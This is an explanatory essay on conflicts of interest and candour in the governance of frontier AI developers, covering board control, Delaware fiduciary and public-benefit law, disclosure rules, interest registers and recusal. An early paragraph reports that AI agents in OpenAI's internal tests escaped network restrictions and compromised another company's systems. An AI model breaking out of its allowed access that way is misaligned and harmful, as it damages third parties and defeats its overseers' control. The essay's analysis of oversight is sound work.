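# Conflicts of interest and candour in the governance of frontier AI developers

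## Who oversees a frontier AI developer, and what can bias or mislead them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Five stand out in late 2026: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta; and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, earlier in the year. Statutes usually define these developers by computing power and revenue. California's frontier AI law of 2025, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

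Frontier AI developers decide which systems to train, how long to test them and when to release them, and these decisions can affect people who have no dealings with the companies. Between May and July 2026, for example, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Boards, trusts, outside evaluators and governments are supposed to oversee such decisions, but they can do so well only if their own interests do not bias their judgement and the people they oversee tell them the truth.

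### The chain of oversight

Staff who build and test the models report to executives. Executives answer to a board of directors, which chooses the chief executive and supervises the leadership. Directors answer to shareholders, who in an ordinary company can elect, remove and sue them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added another body with power over who sits on the board, a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic. The company answers to governments, which make and enforce the law, and more loosely to the public.

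Each level of this chain gets most of its facts from the level it is supposed to supervise, and facts can be lost on the way up without anybody lying. In the OpenAI incident, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A director who asked in June for everything the engineers understood would still not have learned what was going on.

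Rosenbacke and colleagues also observe that different people hold the ability to build a model, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. Outside evaluators can examine a model and warn about it, but they cannot halt its release. Governments can regulate only within their borders. The company's own executives and board therefore hold most of the power to stop a model, so it matters who chooses them.

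| Developer | Who elects and can remove the directors | Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the chief executive | Who informs the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit whose directors choose their own successors | The board of OpenAI Group, the operating company | Chief executive Sam Altman and his executives |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for four of seven seats; shareholders, with the co-founders holding 50.1% of the vote, for three | The board | Chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board |
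| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes | Alphabet's management for DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis; Alphabet's board for its own chief executive, Sundar Pichai | Pichai, to whom Hassabis reports |
| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes | The board | Zuckerberg, chair and chief executive |
| SpaceX/xAI | Shareholders; Musk holds a majority of the votes, and only holders of the Class B shares, a class he controls, can remove him as a director | The board cannot dismiss Musk on its own; that takes a vote of the Class B holders | Musk, chief executive |

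Meta's board can dismiss the chief executive, but the chief executive has the votes to replace the board. SpaceX's board cannot dismiss Musk. Under the company's filing for its stock market listing in June 2026, only the holders of Class B shares, which carry extra votes, can remove him as chief executive or as a director, and he controls that class. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the listing concentrated power with Musk, whereas Anthropic's plan spreads it among the company's founders. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders hold a single special share through a company called Founder LLC. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four founders who agree can outvote every public investor.

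The trust's majority on Anthropic's board is less secure than the table suggests. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) both report that the trust has four of the seven seats. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which is weaker evidence because it is an aggregator's rewrite of a news agency report, adds that the trust fills only three of them alone. The fourth needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee. She can do so because, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's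 rules, which don't require such companies to have an independent nominating committee. The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and would have to work through the directors it elects.

Vacancies also matter. In early October, before the listing, one of the trust's four seats was empty. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) noted that the chief executive had the casting vote in a tie.

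### Conflict of interest and candour

A conflict of interest is a personal, financial, family, political or institutional stake that could bias a person's judgement in a role, whether or not it does. Saying that someone has one does not accuse them of wrongdoing. For example, Google owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, while Google DeepMind competes with Anthropic. A Google executive advising on either company's plans would have an institutional conflict, even if the advice were honest.

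Candour means telling overseers what they need to know without waiting to be asked, and without lying to them or misleading them. An executive who tells the board that a model "passed its safety tests" but omits that the company halved the time for testing is not being candid, even though the statement is true.

Conflicts of interest and a lack of candour can each occur without the other. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, an American company that leased railway cars, approved its sale for $55 a share after a meeting of about two hours. The chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had suggested that price to the buyer himself, but he did not tell the directors this or explain how he had arrived at the figure. Nobody accused the directors of self-dealing, yet the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) that they had breached their duty because they had voted without informing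 themselves. OpenAI's directors accused Sam Altman of a lack of candour when they dismissed him in November 2023.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a fully informed director with a financial stake. He knows about as much as anyone about the risks in the company's models. At the end of September 2026 he also held about 245 million shares, including certain options, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. If delaying a model for further tests cut the share price by 10%, he would lose about $2 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so the loss to the part he keeps would be about $400 million. More information would not remove that stake. On the day of the listing he said that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence in its systems. He may well mean it, but outsiders have no way to check whether he does.

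Staff have the same financial incentive, and everyone above them relies on the facts they provide. NPR estimates the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion.

### The duties of care and loyalty

In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors and executives owe the company two fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the material facts reasonably available and to deliberate properly, though courts find a breach only if directors were grossly negligent. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. Roughly speaking, a lack of candour undermines the duty of care, and a conflict of interest threatens the duty of loyalty.

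The business judgement rule protects directors who have no personal stake, inform themselves and act in good faith. Under this presumption, judges will not second-guess a decision because it turned out badly. After the Trans Union case, Delaware allowed companies to write into their charters that directors owe no damages for breaching the duty of care, and most large companies have done so. Charters cannot excuse disloyalty in the same way, so directors run much more financial risk by voting for private gain than by voting in ignorance.

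### What a public benefit corporation changes

Both duties ordinarily serve the shareholders' interests, which sometimes leaves directors very little choice. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as an example in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, according to Gadinis, the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate.

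OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form meant to loosen that constraint. A PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Had Twitter been a PBC, its board could have weighed the effect on public debate against the price.

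However, the statute gives the balancing duty little force. Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, directors owe no duty to the affected outsiders. They satisfy the requirement if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if some people of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Owning the company's shares does not by itself count as a conflict. So Dario Amodei's holding plainly could bias him in the everyday sense, but it would not alone deprive him of the law's deference when the board weighs safety against profit. Without a conflict, a failure to balance is not a breach of loyalty unless the charter makes it one, so directors will seldom have to pay damages.

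Only shareholders may sue to enforce the balance, and section 367 requires them to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. For Anthropic, at $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, which a few dozen well-off investors could pool. OpenAI has delayed its listing, so its shareholders need the full 2%, which is worth $20 billion for every $1 trillion of valuation. But OpenAI also has the attorneys general of Delaware and California as enforcers, because its foundation is a charity and they supervise it.

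Listing has therefore made it much easier to bring a case against Anthropic, but no easier to win. Shareholders may not want to sue anyway, since a person who buys shares for profit has no obvious reason to sue a board for giving too little weight to the public interest. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that PBC status legally allows directors to weigh the public interest without making them accountable to the public, and gives that gap as the company's reason for creating the trust. The few other listed PBCs, such as the spectacle maker Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, offer little guidance because they are far smaller and sell nothing comparably dangerous.

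### Why shareholders may not be enough

Anthropic justifies its unusual governance by pointing to externalities, the harms or benefits of a transaction to people who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate price and terms with a company, but the general public can neither negotiate nor vote for directors. The larger the share of harm that falls on the public, the less reliable shareholders' interests are as a guide to what the company should do.

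Lawsuits by injured people close part of the gap, because damages turn harm to outsiders into a cost for shareholders. They stop working when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a new model that would add $15 billion to its value but carries a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. Even if courts took everything the company had, shareholders could lose no more than their $1 trillion, an expected loss of $10 billion. Releasing the model is therefore worth about $5 billion to them, even though the expected damage is $50 billion, most of it to other people.

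Companies can also ignore much smaller harms for years. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise the matter at its annual meetings. This counts against a simple version of Anthropic's argument, because some shareholders did speak up for outsiders, though they lacked the votes.

Existing spending commitments make delay even harder. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and about $70 billion of that falls due within twelve months. That $70 billion is roughly a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion a quarter. The company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford a pause of some months, but a long one would be harder to afford.

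Anthropic also says that safety and commercial success usually favour the same day-to-day decisions, which is plausible, and that its governance structure matters mainly in extreme events. That makes it hard to judge from ordinary years whether the structure works.

### The case for regulation and competition instead

Some scholars doubt that internal governance should be relied on to protect outsiders. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argued in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) that directors told to serve all stakeholders have little incentive to do so, become less accountable to shareholders, and give lawmakers an excuse to delay rules that would protect outsiders directly. Tallarita raised a similar doubt about Anthropic, telling NPR that founders and employees could ally against the company's trust in a dispute over whether to hold back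 a model. All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve the trust if they act together.

Another objection, specific to a race, is that even a perfectly governed company that pauses alone may lose its place while its rivals carry on, leaving the world no safer. A law binds all the competitors, at least within one country. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and propose public disclosure first, then contracts that would give an outsider the power to stop development, and finally legislation.

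The argument for competition is that a developer with a reputation for safety will win customers and staff, and rivals will copy it. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". Competition is the weaker of the two alternatives, because buyers pay to reduce the risks they notice and bear themselves, and the risks at issue fall on people who are not buyers. Industry testimony gives the argument little support. Altman described the rivalry between developers in November 2026 as a "race dynamic in the fog of war", and thought it was bad.

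The objection about competition between developers seems right as far as it goes, and rules that bind every developer would do more than any one company's charter. But regulators rely on the same internal reporting as a company's directors, and they are further from its source. When a government asks whether a model is safe to release, the answer comes from tests that the company's staff largely ran and from executives who chose what to pass on. An official is even less likely than a director to notice what those executives left out.

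## Finding and recording the interests of directors and executives

A board can only deal with conflicts of interest it knows about, and the person with the conflict often knows the most about it. Companies therefore ask directors and executives to declare their interests, and keep the answers in a register. Listed American companies already do part of this through yearly questionnaires, because securities law and stock exchange rules require them to report certain ties. But those rules exist to protect investors, and they miss several interests that could bias a decision about releasing a model.

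### What goes into a register

The register should cover every director, executive, trustee and safety committee member, and anyone who can approve or delay a release, such as the heads of research and safety. Candidates for the board should complete their entries before the board appoints them. Each entry should include the interests of close relatives and other members of the household, because a husband's shares can bias his wife's judgement about as much as her own shares can.

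Equity in the developer is usually the largest item. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, had a stake worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026, according to NDTV Profit. The entry should also give any conditions on the shares. Financial Express reports that at the end of 2025 Dario Amodei had about 1.7 million stock units that would turn into shares only if Anthropic's listing took effect. At the offer price of $83, these units are worth about $143 million. They are worth far less than his other shares, but they gave him a personal reason to favour listing while the company was still deciding.

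Outside holdings matter when the other company sells to the developer, buys from it or competes with it. Altman's wealth comes largely from investments outside OpenAI, including stakes in Reddit, the payments company Stripe and the nuclear fusion company Helion. A register also needs to record control of investment funds, even when the person in control takes no profit. Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, described below, is the best-known case.

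Family ties are easy to declare but hard to remove. Daniela Amodei chairs the board that would have to decide whether to dismiss her brother. A director's other jobs can create less obvious conflicts. Vas Narasimhan, who joined Anthropic's board in April 2026, is also chief executive of the drug company Novartis. If Anthropic had to decide how freely its models may help with biological research, stricter limits might make the models safer but less useful to Novartis.

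The register should include political spending because it publicly commits people to one side of an argument. Brockman was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. An executive in that position has a reason to delay telling the board that a model is dangerous, since the news would strengthen the case for regulation.

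Expected future jobs are the hardest item to record, because often nothing is in writing. In November 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, signed a staff letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had assured OpenAI's employees that it had positions for them. While that offer stood, a serving director had a possible job with a company whose interests could differ from OpenAI's. A register should therefore cover offers and serious discussions as well as signed contracts.

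Past jobs are simpler, and American lobbyists must already declare senior government posts they held in the previous twenty years. One registration with the Clerk of the House of Representatives, for a client working on AI, lists a lobbyist's earlier posts with House committees and the National Security Council.

### Keeping the register accurate

A yearly questionnaire is too slow for a company that can sign a contract worth billions between questionnaires. Senior American officials have to report most share trades within 45 days, and a developer could reasonably ask its directors and executives to report changes in their interests within two weeks. They should also confirm their entries before each major release, financing or supply contract.

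The company's general counsel usually collects the answers but generally reports to the chief executive, so should not be the only person to check the chief executive's entry. A committee of independent directors, with its own lawyers, could compare the entries with securities filings, company registries and suppliers' lists of shareholders. This will catch forgotten holdings and some hidden ones but not a private promise of a job, so the company also needs to make a false or incomplete entry a ground for dismissal.

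All independent directors and any regulator with power over the company should be able to read the full register. The public needs only the name of each outside company and a rough band for the value of the holding, which would let outsiders spot a conflict without revealing where anyone lives. The security concern is real, as Anthropic spent $2.75 million on Dario Amodei's personal protection in 2025.

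### The securities rule and the stock exchange's test

Item 404 of Regulation S-K (eCFR, *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*) requires listed companies in the United States to disclose certain deals with insiders. The rule applies when the company takes part in a transaction worth more than $120,000 and a "related person" has a direct or indirect material interest in it. Related persons are directors, executive officers, candidates for the board, holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and the immediate families of all these people. Immediate family includes stepchildren, in-laws, and anyone sharing the household except tenants and employees.

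The company must name the person, explain the connection and state the dollar value of the deal and of the person's interest in it. It must also describe its procedure for approving such deals and identify any that did not go through it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has enforced the rule against Shift4 Payments, a payment processor, which settled charges that it had failed to disclose payments to close relatives of its executives and directors.

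Item 404 has large exemptions. Owning part of another company does not by itself give a person an indirect material interest if that person and the developer's other related persons together hold less than 10% of its equity. Deals priced by competitive bidding are also exempt. The 5% test for shareholders counts only voting shares, which matters at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Google and Amazon receive non-voting shares, while Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's. An investor with only non-voting shares would not count as a related person because of them, however much it sold to the company. The company could still choose to disclose the connection.

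The SEC proposed in May 2026 to lighten these duties. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework and Reform Registered Offerings* lists related-party transactions among the disclosures the proposal would reduce or remove for many companies. Newly listed companies would qualify for the lighter requirements for at least five years, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* (2026). If the SEC adopted the proposal in that form, Anthropic could probably disclose less until late 2031, during the years when its investors will know least about how its board behaves.

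Nasdaq's Rule 5605 deals with people rather than transactions. Under its fixed limits, a director is not independent if:

- the company employed the director at any time in the past three years, or a family member was one of its executive officers in that period;
- the director or a family member accepted more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of the past three years, leaving aside fees for board service and a relative's pay for an ordinary job;
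- the director or a family member is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of an organisation that trades with the company, and the payments in any of the past three years exceeded 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more.

The 5% limit is very generous for a company as large as a frontier developer. Anthropic had revenue of about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, so Novartis could buy up to about $1.75 billion of Anthropic's services a year before the limit affected Narasimhan.

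A director who passes the fixed limits counts as independent only if the board also decides that the director has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgement. Securities Lawyer 101 (2026) advises boards to record the ties they considered and how they weighed them. The register is therefore useful even to a board that only wants to satisfy Nasdaq. Owning shares in the company, however many, does not by itself prevent a finding of independence. A controlled company such as Anthropic does not need a majority of independent directors, but every member of its audit committee must be independent.

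### Personal ties in the Delaware courts

Delaware judges can look at relationships that neither rule measures. In early 2001 four directors of the software company Oracle sold shares shortly before it announced disappointing results and its share price fell 21% in a day. One of them, the chief executive Larry Ellison, sold about $894 million worth. Shareholders sued on the company's behalf, alleging insider trading, and Oracle appointed a committee of two newer directors to decide whether the case should continue. The committee's lawyers interviewed seventy witnesses, and the committee recommended in a 1,110-page report that Oracle drop the claims.

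Strine (2003), in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, refused to let a committee of two Stanford professors end a case against Oracle directors. One of the accused directors was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the committee members. Another had given nearly $600,000 to parts of the university close to that same member, and a third, Ellison, had given Stanford millions and was considering giving much more. The judge held that asking the professors to accuse a colleague and two benefactors of their university left too much doubt about their impartiality, although nobody had bribed them and he did not find that they had acted in bad faith. He also disclosed in a footnote that he had spoken the year before at a Stanford programme that one of the professors ran, which is a good model for a small entry in a register.

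The ruling is unusual because courts rarely reject such a committee's request (Dallum, 2009). H2O's *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, part of a law-school casebook, explains that the committee had to prove its independence, so social ties counted for more than they would have at the start of a lawsuit, when shareholders have to raise doubts about independence.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholders can sometimes do so even at that earlier stage. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people, and a shareholder wanted to sue the company's leaders, including its chief executive, Paul Kruse. One director had spent his whole career at the company, where the Kruse family had hired him as an assistant and he had risen to chief financial officer. The family had also led a fundraising effort, after which a local college named a building for him.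 The Delaware Supreme Court, with Strine now chief justice, held that there was reason to doubt whether the director could decide impartially whether to sue Kruse. He had earlier voted against Kruse on board leadership, but this did not remove the doubt, because suing someone is a much more serious step.

The same reasoning could apply to ties among AI founders. Anthropic's seven co-founders left OpenAI together, and some of them met more than a decade ago, according to The Straits Times. A court would have good reason to ask whether one of them could decide fairly whether to sue another.

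A court can doubt a board's independence from someone and still rule in that person's favour later. In 2018 another Delaware judge found that Oracle's board was not independent enough of Ellison to decide whether to sue over a purchase in which he had a stake (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *Delaware Chancery Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Oracle Shareholder Derivative Action*, 2018). Ellison eventually won that case, as he had won the insider-trading case.

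Delaware's legislature limited the courts' discretion in March 2025. If a listed company's board has found a director independent under the exchange's rules, courts must now presume that the director is disinterested in any deal he or she is not a party to. A shareholder needs substantial and specific facts to overcome that presumption. Nasdaq's narrower test is therefore the starting point in many disputes involving Anthropic. OpenAI is not listed, so its directors do not get the presumption. SpaceX is a Texas company, so these Delaware rules do not apply to it.

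### A 2% stake in a chip supplier

Suppose a listed developer is about to place a large order with a chip supplier. The supplier is worth $3 billion, and one of the developer's directors owns 2% of it, a holding of $60 million. If the order raises the supplier's value by 10%, the director gains $6 million. That would equal about fourteen years' pay for an outside director at Anthropic, who will receive $100,000 in cash and $325,000 in stock a year.

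| Test | What matters | Result for this director |
|---|---|---|
| Item 404 | A related person's material interest in a deal above $120,000 | No disclosure, because the stake is below 10% |
| Nasdaq's fixed limits | Jobs, pay from the developer, and control or senior posts at the supplier | The director passes |
| Nasdaq's judgement by the board | Any relationship that would interfere with independent judgement | Depends on whether the board knows about the shares and takes them seriously |
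| Delaware courts | Whether the gain is material to this director | Depends on the director's wealth, and only if a shareholder sues |
| A full register | Any holding in a supplier, customer or competitor | The board sees the stake before it votes |

The director's gain is not pay from the developer, so Nasdaq's $120,000 limit does not apply to it. Item 404 would allow an even bigger gain to go unreported, since a director who owned 9.9% of the supplier would make nearly $30 million on the order and still be exempt. If a director owned 2% and their brother-in-law owned another 8%, the combined 10% would end the exemption, and the developer would have to consider whether the interest was material.

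A court would consider how much $6 million matters to the particular director. It is 30% of the wealth of a director worth $20 million, but 0.06% for one worth $10 billion. This approach makes some sense, but the court's answer is hard to predict and comes long after the company has placed the order. The fixed limits are predictable but miss the conflict. If the register has a low threshold, the director spends a few minutes filling in a form, and the board judges whether the stake matters.

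### The OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI launched its Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, using money from Microsoft and other outside investors. The companies it backed could get early access to OpenAI's systems. Altman, not OpenAI, legally owned and controlled the fund, but this was not widely known until the news site Axios reported it in February 2024.

Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, even though he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI had already said that putting the fund in Altman's name was the quickest way to start it, that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. In March 2024 control of the fund passed to Ian Hathaway, one of its partners. After Toner's interview,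 OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the events around Altman's dismissal.

These accounts are compatible. Toner complained that the directors had not been aware of who owned the fund, and OpenAI explained why Altman owned it and what he earned from it. A person can control a fund without earning money from it and still decide which founders receive money and early access to valuable technology, and those founders may later return the favour. OpenAI's explanation therefore addresses the suspicion that Altman profited from the fund, but not Toner's complaint about disclosure.

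Neither Item 404 nor Nasdaq's rules applied, because OpenAI was a private company. A short entry in a register would have been enough. It would have named Altman as the owner of the fund's manager, stated that he had no money in the fund and no share of its profits, and described his power over its investments. The directors could then have checked the entry against the fund's agreements.

### Whether a chief executive should own equity

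Altman now regrets having so little stake in OpenAI. In an interview with Vanity Fair, whose parent company has a content deal with OpenAI, he said that he owned no shares directly and had only a tiny indirect stake through an old investment in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called the choice a mistake and the lack of equity a "big trust-destroying thing". According to Infobae, he told the podcaster Raj Shamani in November that it had confused many people because it departed from the usual reason for founding a company. At The New York Times' DealBook Summit, he said he should have listened to Brockman, who had urged him to take equity.

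Altman's argument is mainly about appearances. People distrust a motive they cannot identify, and a large shareholding is easy to understand. He may be right, but that does not mean shares would improve his decisions. They would also have made him far richer, so his view calls for some caution. When Vanity Fair's interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and then spoke of interesting work and the wish to leave a mark. Ambition of that kind can bias a decision about releasing a model as easily as money can, and a register of interests cannot quantify it.

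Equity in the developer can discourage an executive from favouring his outside investments, though its effect depends on the decision. If a developer overpays a chip supplier by $300 million and the supplier's value rises by the same amount, a chief executive who owns 2% of the supplier and no shares in the developer gains $6 million. If he also owned 3% of the developer, his share of the overpayment would be $9 million, and the deal would leave him $3 million worse off.

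But as with Dario Amodei's shares, the same equity makes a delay for safety tests expensive. A 10% fall in the developer's value would cost the chief executive with a 3% stake $3 billion on paper. The temptation to avoid a delay is therefore 500 times as large as the $6 million temptation that the shares removed.

Equity also gives executives a reason to avoid accidents, because an accident can destroy the value of their shares. This is the best safety argument for equity, and it is a good one for accidents that mainly hurt the company. It is much weaker for harm that falls mostly on other people, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth.

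Altman told Vanity Fair that OpenAI would put its mission before its share price once it was listed, and that if the price fell, "then it falls". If OpenAI's value halved, he would lose almost nothing directly, while Brockman would lose about $15 billion. Altman is therefore better placed than Brockman to accept a costly delay, although he depends on advice from colleagues who do hold shares.

Having no equity in the developer does not make its chief executive independent. Nasdaq's rule would disqualify him as an employee whatever he owned, and the board can learn very little about his incentives from his salary of about $76,000 a year. A chief executive without equity probably has one fewer reason to hurry the release of a model. But when the developer contracts with companies in which he has invested, he has less to lose from a bad deal than an executive with shares in the developer, so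 the board should check his outside holdings more closely.

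## Deciding what to do about a conflict: disclose, recuse, divest or refuse

Once a register shows that someone has a stake in a decision, the board must choose whether to note the interest and carry on, keep the person out of the decision, require them to give up the interest, or turn down the deal. The stronger remedies have greater drawbacks in lost expertise, forced sales or missed business, so a small conflict rarely justifies them.

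### Disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and the others depend on it. But it leaves the person's interest and influence unchanged, and relies on colleagues to discount the person's advice by the right amount.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people do this. Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other volunteers, who could examine the jars up close, advised them. The guessers earned more for accurate guesses, and in one group so did the advisers. In the other two groups the advisers earned more when the guess was high, and the guessers knew this in only one of them.

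Advisers without a conflict suggested an average of about $16.50 a jar, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough. Their average guess was about $18, compared with $17 when the conflict was hidden, and they earned less money as a result.

Cain and colleagues gave two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Some advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and others may feel that having warned the listener entitles them to push harder. Their *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) examined both explanations and also found that people discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. A board can make the same comparison by getting a second valuation from someone with no stake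 in the deal.

Researchers have since disagreed about how far the result extends beyond the laboratory. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) review experiments in which feedback, sanctions or social norms reduced the harm, but they argue that disclosure works best in experiments where the adviser is unrealistically obviously lying on purpose. Cain helped to run the original experiment, so he is not a neutral reviewer. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, gave advisers reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure could still make matters worse.

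Directors have advantages over these volunteers, since they meet repeatedly, can check figures and can dismiss an executive who misleads them. But an executive who sincerely believes in a company he has backed for a decade is harder to discount than a stranger who is obviously selling something. Relying on disclosure alone for a large deal would be unwise.

### Recusal

Recusal means withdrawing from a decision, but boards often treat it as simply not voting. By the time the board votes, someone has already chosen the supplier, decided which alternatives to show the board and negotiated most of the price.

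A person who is fully recused from a deal should not receive the papers about it, because they may reveal the highest price the company would pay. The person should also leave the room when the deal is discussed, stay out of private conversations about it, and not vote. Staff working on the deal should report to someone else until it is finished, and that person should also judge their work on it for pay and promotion.

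The last requirement is the hardest to meet when the conflicted person is the chief executive, because almost everyone reports to him. Sam Altman testified in May 2026 that he had recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he is a major investor. He said the recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire. Under that description, he could still propose a deal and discuss it with the people who will assess it. When he did propose one, some employees stayed out of the channel set up to discuss it on Slack, a workplace messaging service, because they feared their comments might end up in court, according to Mint's *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line between OpenAI's interests*. The discussion may therefore have missed the most useful doubts.

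Recusal can also deprive the company of the person who knows most about a deal. Altman held a large stake in the social media company Reddit when he helped negotiate its $200 million data deal with OpenAI. He testified that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context. That was a reasonable ground for consulting him, but he could have answered questions in writing and left the negotiating to someone else.

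Some conflicts are too broad for recusal to work. Altman said securing energy and computing resources takes up "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI. He can recuse himself from a contract with Helion, but he still helps decide how much electricity OpenAI will need, how soon, and whether to sign with other suppliers first. These decisions all affect what a contract with Helion would be worth.

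### Blind trusts, divestment and refusing the deal

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what the trust buys or sells. This works fairly well for ordinary listed shares, because after a while the owner no longer knows what the trust holds. It would do little to reduce the conflict from Altman's stake in Helion, which is about a third of the company. There are few buyers for so large a share of a private company, so he would know that the trustee probably still held it, and he would read about its value in the news.

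Divestment, or selling the asset, removes the financial interest unless the buyer is a relative or a family fund. But a quick sale of a large private stake may fetch much less than its reported value. Altman might also have to repay some borrowing first, because he has pledged start-up shares as collateral for a credit line with JPMorgan. According to Mint, boards of listed companies usually bar top executives from holding significant stakes in outside ventures. A board has the most power to insist on divestment before it appoints someone.

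Selling an entire financial stake does not remove a person's other loyalties. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which develops brain-computer interfaces, and sits on its board. His spokesperson says he owns no equity in it, but as a director he owes it a duty of loyalty, so he would have duties to both sides in a deal between OpenAI and Merge.

Refusing a deal is the surest way to stop a conflict from distorting it, but the developer may lose a good supplier. The developer also has to refuse to help that supplier in other ways. OpenAI declined to invest in Helion but signed an agreement to buy its electricity, and Helion then cited the agreement when it sought money from other investors.

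A full recusal would probably be enough for the outside director in the earlier example, who owned 2% of a chip supplier. If a chief executive owns a third of a company in a field he works on every week, the board should either require him to sell his stake or avoid dealing with that company.

### What Delaware law requires

Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law covers deals between a company and its directors or officers, or organisations in which they have a role or a financial interest. Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) rewrote it in March 2025. A court now cannot block such a deal, or award damages against a director or officer, because of the conflict if the deal meets any one of three conditions:

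1. All members of the board, or of a committee, know the material facts about the interest and the deal, and a majority of the disinterested directors approve it in good faith and without gross negligence.
2. A majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders approve it, and those shareholders are informed and free from coercion.
3. The deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

These are safe harbours, procedures that shield a decision from legal challenge, and none of them requires recusal. The conflicted director may propose the deal, negotiate it, attend the meeting and vote, although that vote does not count towards the majority of disinterested directors. The other directors must know about any part the conflicted director played in starting or negotiating the deal. So the recusal Altman described went further than section 144 requires, though it left out much of what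 a full recusal should cover.

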